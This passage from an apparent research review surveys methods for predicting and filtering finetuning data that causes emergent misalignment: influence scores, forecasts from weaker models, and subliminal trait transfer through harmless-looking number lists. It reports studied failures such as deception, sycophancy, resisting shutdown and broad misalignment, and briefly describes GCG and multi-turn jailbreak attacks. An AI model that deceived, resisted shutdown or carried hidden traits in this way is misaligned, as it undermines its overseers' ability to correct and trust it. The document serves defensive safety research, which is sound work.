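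For example, suppose a model has two parameters and ∇φ = (1, 1). The error's curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Example A pushes the parameters by (2, 0) and example B by (0, 1). Without the correction for curvature, A scores 2 and B scores 1. With it, A scores 2/4 = 0.5 and B scores 1, so the order reverses. The cosine similarity between the push and ∇φ takes less compute, but it ignores curvature and the length of the gradients. It gives A and B the same score, 0.71.

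For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, approximates each layer separately using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then uses the gradients of individual examples to correct the estimated curvature in each direction.

Even exact influence scores could be poor predictors of what filtering does. The formula assumes a tiny change in the weight of one example, but a filter removes many examples at once. It also assumes the model has reached a minimum of the training loss, but finetuning often stops after a single pass through the data. Adding up the scores also ignores interactions between examples. If two examples have the same effect on the model, removing only one of them may change nothing.

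### Ranking examples that are all bad

Paulo and colleagues finetuned eleven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. Each topic had its own dataset of 5,900 examples. To measure emergent misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. Some questions asked for advice, such as how to put out burning oil, and others were less like the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Qwen 3 32B rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

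They also used these answers to compute ∇φ, weighting each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, and features they share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. Like Goodfire's probe for preference data, the method needs a model that has already learned the bad behaviour.

The scores were computed from the test questions, which could have made the results look too good, but scores based on only half of the questions worked about as well on the full set. The same judge supplied both the weights and the final ratings, which is a weakness, although its ratings correlated at about 0.9 with GPT-4.1-mini's.

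Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B. Before finetuning, more than 95% of its answers were aligned. The table shows the results after finetuning on career advice, with influence scores from EK-FAC. WildGuard is a classifier for harmful requests and answers. For each filter, the researchers trained the model twelve times, once for each combination of four random seeds and three orderings of the data.

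| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores passed the removal test, but the filter was nearly useless as a safety measure. A developer who knew that a dataset made 45% of a model's answers misaligned would discard the whole dataset rather than filter it to get 40%. The result matters because every example in the dataset was bad advice, and the scores still reflected differences among the examples that affected the model.

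Answers at the two ends of the ranking also read differently. One of the most influential tells a person returning to work to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency, and adds that Seattle bans networking meetups. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one, which is poor advice that a careless assistant might give in good faith. Removing many answers like the second raises the share of absurd ones in the dataset, which may be why misalignment rose.

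Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose. Removing a fifth of the data has so little effect partly because the remaining examples can produce the same behaviour.

To test whether the scores also ranked examples between the extremes, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Misalignment was about 20 percentage points below the random baseline for the least influential group and 20 points above it for the most influential. It generally rose with influence across the groups in between, though not at every step, so the scores are informative across the whole range.

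Some of the difference may come from how well the models learned to give bad advice in the first place. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice within the domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on everything. The scores may partly reflect how easy an example is to learn from, rather than how likely it is to make bad behaviour spread to other subjects.

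### Harmful content and harmful effects

An example's content alone gives some information about its effect. In the ten-group test, WildGuard's ranking also put the examples in roughly the right order, but the differences between groups were mostly smaller. Paulo and colleagues point out that WildGuard wasn't designed to rank texts that are all harmful, and think a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

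To find out what makes an example influential, the researchers had a language model rate the advice for five properties: how wrong it was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The length of an example and the model's error on it barely predicted its influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation.

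The researchers then gave WildGuard an easier task by mixing bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. The paper still says that EK-FAC filters better, but its appendix supports only a small advantage. When the researchers removed the highest-scored fifth of the data, models were slightly less misaligned with EK-FAC's scores than with WildGuard's. When they trained only on the fifth that either method rated safest, the models did not become misaligned at all.

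The small gap is less surprising given how much data the filters removed. Half of the mixed dataset was bad advice, so a filter that removes a fifth of the dataset doesn't need to find every bad example. All of the examples WildGuard selected were bad advice, as were 96% of EK-FAC's. At that threshold, WildGuard's better detection brought almost no benefit, and the result depended mostly on which bad examples each method chose.

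A developer who wanted to remove all the bad advice would have to remove half of the data, so accurate detection would matter much more. If the influence scores of good and bad advice follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.917 means that removing the half with the highest scores would miss about a sixth of the bad advice. A sixth of the original 5,900 examples is nearly 1,000, and a few hundred were enough to make OLMo misaligned. WildGuard would miss almost none of the bad advice. When harmful examples are easy to recognize, it makes sense to remove them with a content classifier and then use influence scores to look for problems in the remaining data.

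### Scores from another model

The same method worked on all eleven models when each scored its own data. Removing the most influential fifth always led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, and for most models the gap was larger than with WildGuard's scores. For these experiments, Paulo and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is much faster than EK-FAC and had given nearly the same results on OLMo.

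The influence rankings of the examples differed considerably between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education it was sometimes negative, particularly for pairs that included a small Llama model. Repeating the calculation with a different random seed of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation accounts for only part of the difference between models.

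Influence may also be hard to measure in the small Llama models. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that filtering by influence was no better than random removal for Llama 3.2 1B, and suggested that this was because the model has few layers. Choosing particular layers and combining their scores differently made the filter better than random. A low correlation with this model may therefore reflect the scoring method more than which examples affect the model.

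Because nobody knows the true influence of each example, Paulo and colleagues supplemented the correlations with retraining experiments. They filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained OLMo. Filtering with these scores generally shifted misalignment in the right direction, but by less than filtering with OLMo's own scores did. The same was true when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the model being retrained.

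Neither size nor family predicted which scores would transfer best. Some of the best scores for the Qwen and Llama targets came from models of a different family and size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model's scores worked better on the 7B model than on any other, but they produced only half the gap that the 7B model's own scores did. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will give better scores, or that a small model from the same family is the safest choice.

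All eleven models became misaligned to some degree, so the researchers could compute a gradient from each model's misaligned answers. Insecure code hardly affected weak models, so it would have led them to give few such answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. It compared models trained with and without particular data, and found that influence scores are generally more accurate for things a model has learned from the data than for things it hasn't, although the difference was small for two of the grammatical rules it tested.

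### A ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found more encouraging signs of transfer, though for a different behaviour, *abstention*, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Their finetuning data was 64,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples that should most encourage abstention and the 1,600 that should most discourage it.

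Deleting these examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Keeping the requests but replacing the answers with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response" worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 then abstained on 60 to 63% of unanswerable questions, depending on which end of the ranking the researchers rewrote, compared with 47% without any rewriting and 50% when they rewrote random examples.

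The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their most encouraging examples and 49.5% of their most discouraging ones. Two random selections of this size would share 2.5%. Luo and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking to choose which answers to rewrite for the three larger models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with the larger model's own ranking, but usually much stronger than with random selection.

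This is good evidence that a small model can find examples worth rewriting, but it is a weaker test of influence than it seems. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and a ranking that ignored the sign of the score worked about as well as the ordinary one. Apparently an example only had to be relevant to unanswerable questions, whether its original answer encouraged or discouraged abstention, whereas choosing examples to delete also requires the correct sign.

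The models agreed less well about the sign of an example's influence. Of the examples that Gemma 3 4B ranked as most discouraging, 12 to 15% were among the most encouraging for the other three models. This hardly matters when examples are rewritten, because the new answer replaces the old one. But a developer who deleted those examples based on Gemma's scores could remove some of another model's most useful training data.

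Rewriting the examples that most encouraged refusal also made OLMo 2 7B slightly better at refusing harmful requests, raising its HarmBench score from 84% to 86%. But its score for handling harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 52% to 25%. The researchers didn't test whether a smaller model's ranking would work for refusal.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post, also found that deleting examples usually had very little effect. They tried various methods of finding the examples responsible for several broad habits that OLMo models acquire in finetuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. A habit that runs through much of a dataset will survive the loss of its clearest examples, just as a small random share of the bad advice was enough to misalign OLMo.

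### A 0.6-billion-parameter filter for Tulu 3

Deletion did work in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), in which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues filtered all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 with Qwen 3 0.6B. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and removed the highest-scored fifth. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, they used neither a misaligned model nor a curvature correction.

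They made this feasible by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which lets the backward pass stop early, and by compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring the dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

They then finetuned four other models on the filtered data, three times each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded under GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored the examples with the safety rubric that Maini and colleagues wrote for web pages.

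| Target | All data | Random fifth removed | Judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The paper's "up to 22%" reduction is relative and corresponds to a drop in attack success of about 11 percentage points for Qwen 3 1.7B. The filter also gave the lowest success rate on all four models against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of a conversation. Scores on general ability changed little.

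The small model's ranking was clearly useful for models from other families and for a target 13 times its size. But Reddy and colleagues didn't filter the data using a target's own gradients, so their results don't show how much effectiveness was lost by using the small model's scores instead. The filter beat random removal by only 2.7 points on the larger Llama model, which was already hard to attack and so left little room for improvement.

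The results also depended on how much data the filter removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily from 38.0% with no data removed to 30.3% with 20% removed, but rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. The researchers think that beyond a certain point the filter removes examples that support safety.

Their account of the removed data supports this. The filter removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41% of those from a WildGuard dataset, both of which include training on handling harmful requests. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Its gradient may resemble those of unsafe answers because the subject is the same, even though it refuses. A higher threshold keeps more of these refusals.

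Among harmless-looking data, the filter more often removed simple programming tasks and traces in which code failed to run. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may strengthen a habit of complying immediately. This explanation would fit the results with activation scores, but the researchers didn't remove any of these categories separately to see whether safety improved.

### Why insecure code was harder to trace

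The same team got much less consistent results for emergent misalignment. They took two models that other researchers had finetuned on insecure code, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and collected harmful answers from each. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the insecure code examples and of closely matched secure examples, to test whether the insecure examples were more similar.

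| Scoring model | Harmful answers from | AUROC before finetuning | AUROC after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Before finetuning, neither model's gradients separated secure from insecure code well. Afterwards, Mistral's did, even with Qwen's answers as the reference. Qwen's gradients did only slightly better than chance when the reference was Qwen's own answers. With Mistral's answers, they ranked the secure example above the insecure one in about three quarters of pairs, so a developer who filtered by that ranking would mostly delete secure code.

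Smaller models did no better without finetuning. The AUROC was 0.507 for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.590 at 14 billion and 0.552 at 32 billion. So a scoring model of about the size that worked on Tulu 3 was almost no help in identifying which code would cause emergent misalignment.

Reddy and colleagues explain the contrast by how directly the training examples are connected to the bad behavior. Eagerly answering a harmless request and answering a harmful one both involve compliance, which most chat models probably represent in similar ways. A security hole is much less directly connected to a wish to enslave humans, and that connection may exist only in a model that has learned to behave badly. These experiments measured only how well the gradients separated the two kinds of code. Without retraining, we can't tell whether the highest-scored insecure examples also cause the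 most misalignment.

### Choosing a better target or building a better scoring model

An influence score can also depend too much on the particular answers that represent the bad behaviour. If an answer describes a violent revenge plan and mentions privacy law in passing, the highest-scored training examples may be about law. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the answer with a direction in activation space, such as a persona vector for evil. The score then estimates which training examples would increase the model's activation along that direction, rather than which would make a certain answer more likely.

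They tested it on datasets in which half the examples were bad, including medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. For Qwen 2.5 7B and the evil trait, it filtered better than ordinary influence on all four datasets. For flattery, the projection difference, which uses activations alone, was best on two of them.

Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates their score, Concept Influence. The approximation ignores the curvature correction and the way parameter changes affect activations, and it treats the gradient at the activations as the difference between the training answer and the model's own. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. But the approximation became unreliable when the training data was far from the behaviour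 of interest, as when training on mistakes in school mathematics made a model more evil.

They did not carry scores from one model to another, but they found that different scores disagreed even within a single model. This helps in judging the disagreement that Paulo and colleagues found. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence was only 0.37 to 0.45, no higher than many of the correlations between different models on car advice. Two developers with the same model could therefore choose quite different examples if they defined the bad behaviour differently.

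Another option is to make the scoring model more like the target. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds the scoring model by compressing the target. The standard way to compress a weight matrix W is to replace it with a product of two smaller matrices that is as close to W as possible. In a test on a small network, this preserved prediction error fairly well, but the influence rankings deteriorated quickly.

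The reason is that influence depends on more than the model's output. For one weight matrix and without a curvature correction, the influence between a training example and a test example is

(δ · δ′)(h · h′),

where h and h′ are the inputs to the layer for the two examples, and δ and δ′ are the gradients at its output. Two models can make equally good predictions and still differ in these quantities. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the compressed matrix Ŵ to minimize

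‖C_δ^(1/2) (W − Ŵ) C_h^(1/2)‖²,

where C_h and C_δ describe how large the inputs and gradients usually are in each direction. This penalizes errors most where they would change the influence scores most. A second stage trains the small model to match the target's gradients and outputs more closely.

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 target, a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model selected better finetuning data than the ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The tests measured ordinary task performance, so it isn't known whether the method would also preserve rankings for harmful behaviour. The scoring model was still more than a third of the target's size, so the saving is modest, and a developer can use the method only once the target exists.

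### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree less than their main results suggest, partly because they compare borrowed scores with different things. Reddy and colleagues compare them with random removal and a content judge, while Paulo and colleagues compare them with the target model's own scores. A borrowed ranking can easily beat the first two and still do worse than the target's own. Only Luo and colleagues report borrowed rankings that sometimes matched or beat the target's own, and they were rewriting answers rather than deleting examples.

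The variety of the data probably matters too. Tulu 3 ranges from calculus to jailbreak attempts, and the filter removed 8% of one mathematics subset but 41% of the WildGuard examples. Two models' scores can agree on differences this large even if they disagree on the details. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly found that results from small and large models agreed when the datasets were very different. Paulo and colleagues' models instead ranked thousands of pieces of bad career advice, which are much more alike.

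A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an example's score is the sum of a part that all models share, with variance S, and an independent part specific to each model, with variance M. The correlation between two models' scores is then

S / (S + M).

In a varied dataset with S = 4 and M = 1, the correlation is 0.8. If a developer keeps only one kind of example and S falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, although neither model has changed. A smaller S can't explain the negative correlations. Those would require either that some examples have opposite effects on different models or that the scores contain systematic errors.

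Existing data could settle part of the question. Paulo and colleagues could repeat their transfer experiment on the mixture of good and bad advice. If the variety of the data matters, correlations between models should be much higher on the mixture than on the bad advice alone. Reddy and colleagues could score Tulu 3 with Llama 3.1 8B and use the scores to filter that model's own data. This would show how much safety the developer gives up by using the 0.6-billion-parameter model instead. If scoring time grows in proportion to model size, the scoring would take about 13 hours on the same eight GPUs.

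## Forecasting misalignment from the data and from weaker models

Influence scores rank the examples within a dataset, but a developer may first want to know whether finetuning on the dataset is safe. One way to find out is to train a weaker model on it and see how that model behaves. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this with having a language model read the data.

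### The benchmark

Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 *failure modes*, such as sycophancy, deception and resisting shutdown. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that finetuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one of these failures more common. The researchers didn't train every model on every dataset.

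Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one kind of flaw in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user or deliberately half-hearted coding help. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept those that clearly had the flaw but that a safety reviewer would probably pass. Six datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real finetuning collections, Dolci and UltraChat. In ten of these 16, flawed answers make up 10 to 50% of the data.

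Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, with one misaligned option out of four. In one, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option congratulates them. Each model answers every question 20 times before finetuning and 20 times after. A failure counts as having *emerged* only if the increase in misaligned answers is statistically significant across the 200 questions and its average size exceeds

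τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's change after finetuning on each of the six factual datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. If μ is 0.2 percentage points, σ is 0.3 and K is 2, the threshold is 0.8 points, and an increase of 0.5 points doesn't count. Without this rule, shifts of half a point could count as failures.

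For the test, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five models with the highest scores on a public index of general ability. The five are Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B. They are not all larger than the 12 weaker models. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters, while Llama 3.3, one of the weaker models, has 70 billion. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or about 22%.

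### Four signals

The best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before anyone trains the target on the new data.

The *base rate*, α, is how often the failure emerged when the researchers finetuned the weaker models on other datasets. The *coherence score*, γ, measures how consistently and deliberately the new dataset pushes towards that failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report of at most 200 words on any patterns that could teach bad behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates the data's coherence from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of five such ratings.

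The *spillover score*, B, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It is included because misalignment spreads from one failure mode to another, so data that teaches flattery may also make a model more deceptive. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The last signal, b, is how often the target model picks the misaligned option before finetuning.

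A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are each one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. If α is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

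B is the maximum of the γ scores and almost duplicates them (correlation 0.97), so the regression can't separate their effects. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. Leaving γ out didn't make the forecasts worse.

### How good the forecasts were

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it doesn't. Since 22% of failures emerged, always forecasting 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The best forecaster scored 0.134, about a fifth lower.

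| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 | |
| Open model finetuned on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' outcomes | 0.72–0.76 | |
| Regression on α and b only | 0.74 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

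Frontier models forecast poorly when asked directly, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448. When given the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that predicting 22% for every case would have scored better. Fitting the regression to past outcomes seems to matter mostly for making the probabilities accurate.

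The 426 questions concern only 27 finetuned models, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, so this is a smaller test than 426 independent questions would be. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

### What weaker models' outcomes added

For each question, Chen and colleagues gave three frontier models a table of weaker models already finetuned on the same dataset, with each one's rate of misaligned answers before and after finetuning. This raised the AUROC of the frontier models' predictions from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven gave no further improvement. A developer can therefore learn something useful about a stronger model from even one cheap finetuning run on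 a weaker one.

Several factors probably explain why this did worse than reading the data. The table can include only models that someone has already trained on the dataset, so for some questions it is short or empty. A weaker model's outcome also reflects that model's own quirks. In the training data, the failure mode accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The other 40% depended on the particular pairing of model and dataset, or was noise. Reading the data is a way to estimate the dataset's effect without training anything.

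The comparison also somewhat favors the four signals, because they went into a regression fitted to 2,336 past outcomes, while a prompted language model had to interpret the weaker models' outcomes. When GPT-5.6 Sol got the four signals in its prompt instead, its AUROC was 0.785, which was still better than with the table, but by a smaller margin.

The best forecaster also depends on weaker models, because α and the regression's weights come from finetuning those models on other datasets. A regression on α and b alone, which uses no information about the new dataset, did about as well as the frontier models with the table. The natural next step would be to add, as a fifth signal, the share of weaker models in which the failure emerged on the same data. The researchers didn't try this, so their results don't show that reading the data makes training a weaker model unnecessary.

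Overall AUROC can also overstate the usefulness of a forecaster that only predicts which failures are common. A developer worried about deception wants to know which datasets will cause it, and α is the same for all of them, so within a single failure mode α alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Adding b raised this to 0.70, and using all four signals raised it to 0.79. There is no within-failure-mode AUROC for the weaker models' outcomes, although it would best measure how useful they are for choosing data.

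A more serious limitation is that, for a given dataset and failure mode, the forecaster makes nearly the same forecast for every model. Three of its four signals don't depend on the target model, and the fourth has little weight. So although the forecaster can identify dangerous data, it can't predict a failure that appears only in stronger models.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

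Such failures do seem to exist. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) finetuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They compared each with a copy finetuned on secure code. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion), became misaligned with both random seeds. The effect was near zero in the smallest models, and its correlation with model size was 0.67.

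By contrast, all 12 models finetuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and larger models tended to be more severely misaligned (a correlation of 0.90). Tests on the small models therefore correctly showed that the data was harmful but underestimated its effect on larger ones. Weaker models may be most useful when the training data is closely related to the bad behaviour. The bad-advice data from Paulo and colleagues, which misaligned models of about a billion parameters, fits this pattern.

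Misalignment also depends on the length of training. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task of writing insecure code, but significant misalignment appeared only later. A forecast based only on the model and the data would be the same for 8 steps and 40, so it couldn't be right for both. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one training recipe per model.

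Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour's rate was r before finetuning and r′ afterwards, they scored the change as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3. Gemma 3 scored 0.22 at both 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B.

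The two studies are compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion. Below that, differences between model families seem to matter more than size. The two newest models changed least, perhaps because developers have made them more robust. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the finetuning method left part of it unchanged, so its result may be weak evidence of robustness.

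Domingues and colleagues also found that the order of the eight models was similar from one dataset to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could therefore finetune the target once on a standard bad dataset to measure its susceptibility, information that Chen and colleagues' forecaster lacks.

Predicting the kind of misalignment is harder than predicting the amount. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of finetuned models with identical scores on the eight questions most often used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A weaker model with the same overall rate of misalignment as the target could therefore still be a poor predictor of the target's behaviour.

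### Filtering UltraChat

Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster to clean 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. In each round, the forecaster predicted the risk of every failure mode, and a language model with these forecasts in its prompt removed examples that showed the riskiest ones. The rounds ended when no predicted risk was above its level for harmless data. By then, the language model had removed 244 examples.

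The table shows the increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers after finetuning, in percentage points. The increase is averaged over 15 failure modes, with decreases counted as zero.

| Target | All data | Forecast-based filter | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

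Filtering helped on the first three models, but random removal worked better on GPT-4.1. The effects are also tiny. Removing random examples doubled the misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B, which it shouldn't do, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the benefit of filtering.

Filtering had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. GPT-5.5 used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, to talk to versions of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, and rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10. The average over 1,500 conversations was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after finetuning on all the data and 2.91 after finetuning on the filtered data. The last two are statistically indistinguishable. In audits of up to 10 turns, the model finetuned on the filtered data also did no better than the one finetuned on all the data.

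UltraChat may contain too little bad data for this test. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with flattering business advice, filtering reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron. They didn't report open-ended audits of those models.

The forecasts describe whole datasets and are only moderately useful for finding individual examples. In a labelled mixture of good and bad data, adding the forecasts to a classifier's prompt raised the share of half-hearted coding answers it caught from 2% to 21%.

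### A frontier model does the reading

The last step is a simple regression, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the data first, so scoring data this way isn't cheap. Chen and colleagues didn't test smaller models for this step, so their results don't show that a small classifier could do the same job. Frontier models forecast poorly when asked directly, which suggests that the task is hard, though a small model might still manage the narrower job of describing what is wrong with a dataset.

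A developer can often afford to use the frontier model, because it reads only a sample of each dataset and writes one report that can be used for every failure mode and every target. This makes it practical to check a proposed finetuning set, but not to score each page of a web corpus. Training a small model to imitate the reports would be difficult with only 32 datasets.

The benchmark may also make it look easier than it is to find problems by reading the data, because GPT-5 helped build the flawed datasets, keeping only answers whose flaw it could identify, and then looked for problems in the finished data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators can reliably spot biases that have no explicit cues in the text. It proposes a method that takes less compute and requires no reading. The developer averages a model's internal representations of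 the dataset, adds the average to the target model's activations as it answers questions before training, and checks whether its answers change. The paper applies this only to whole datasets, and the developer needs access to the target's activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

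## Traits that pass to a model through data that looks harmless

A forecaster that reads the data can only use what is in the text. But some of what a model learns depends on which model wrote the text, or on what the trained model has already learned. Two datasets can therefore look equally harmless to any reader and still have different effects.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and finetuned another copy of the same model, the *student*, on the numbers without giving it the instruction about owls. According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Preferences also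 passed through code and worked mathematics. When the researchers made teachers broadly misaligned, students trained on the teachers' numbers became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

Cloud and colleagues proved that this should happen, at least for a single small training step, when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student learns to copy the teacher's output by reducing the squared error, its step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the trait is

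d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, and the overlap can have either sign.

### Transfer between different models

The effect varies a lot even when teacher and student are the same model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

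Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, a common finetuning method, trains a small addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. With one LoRA setting, a Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training examples, but only 13% without them. The effect vanished when they finetuned all the weights.

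However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, saw transfer when they finetuned all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also tested whether teacher and student have to start from the same weights. The table gives their results for small Pythia models trained on numbers. The second column is the share of students that ended up more likely to name the target animal than any control student, and the last is the median gain among those students.

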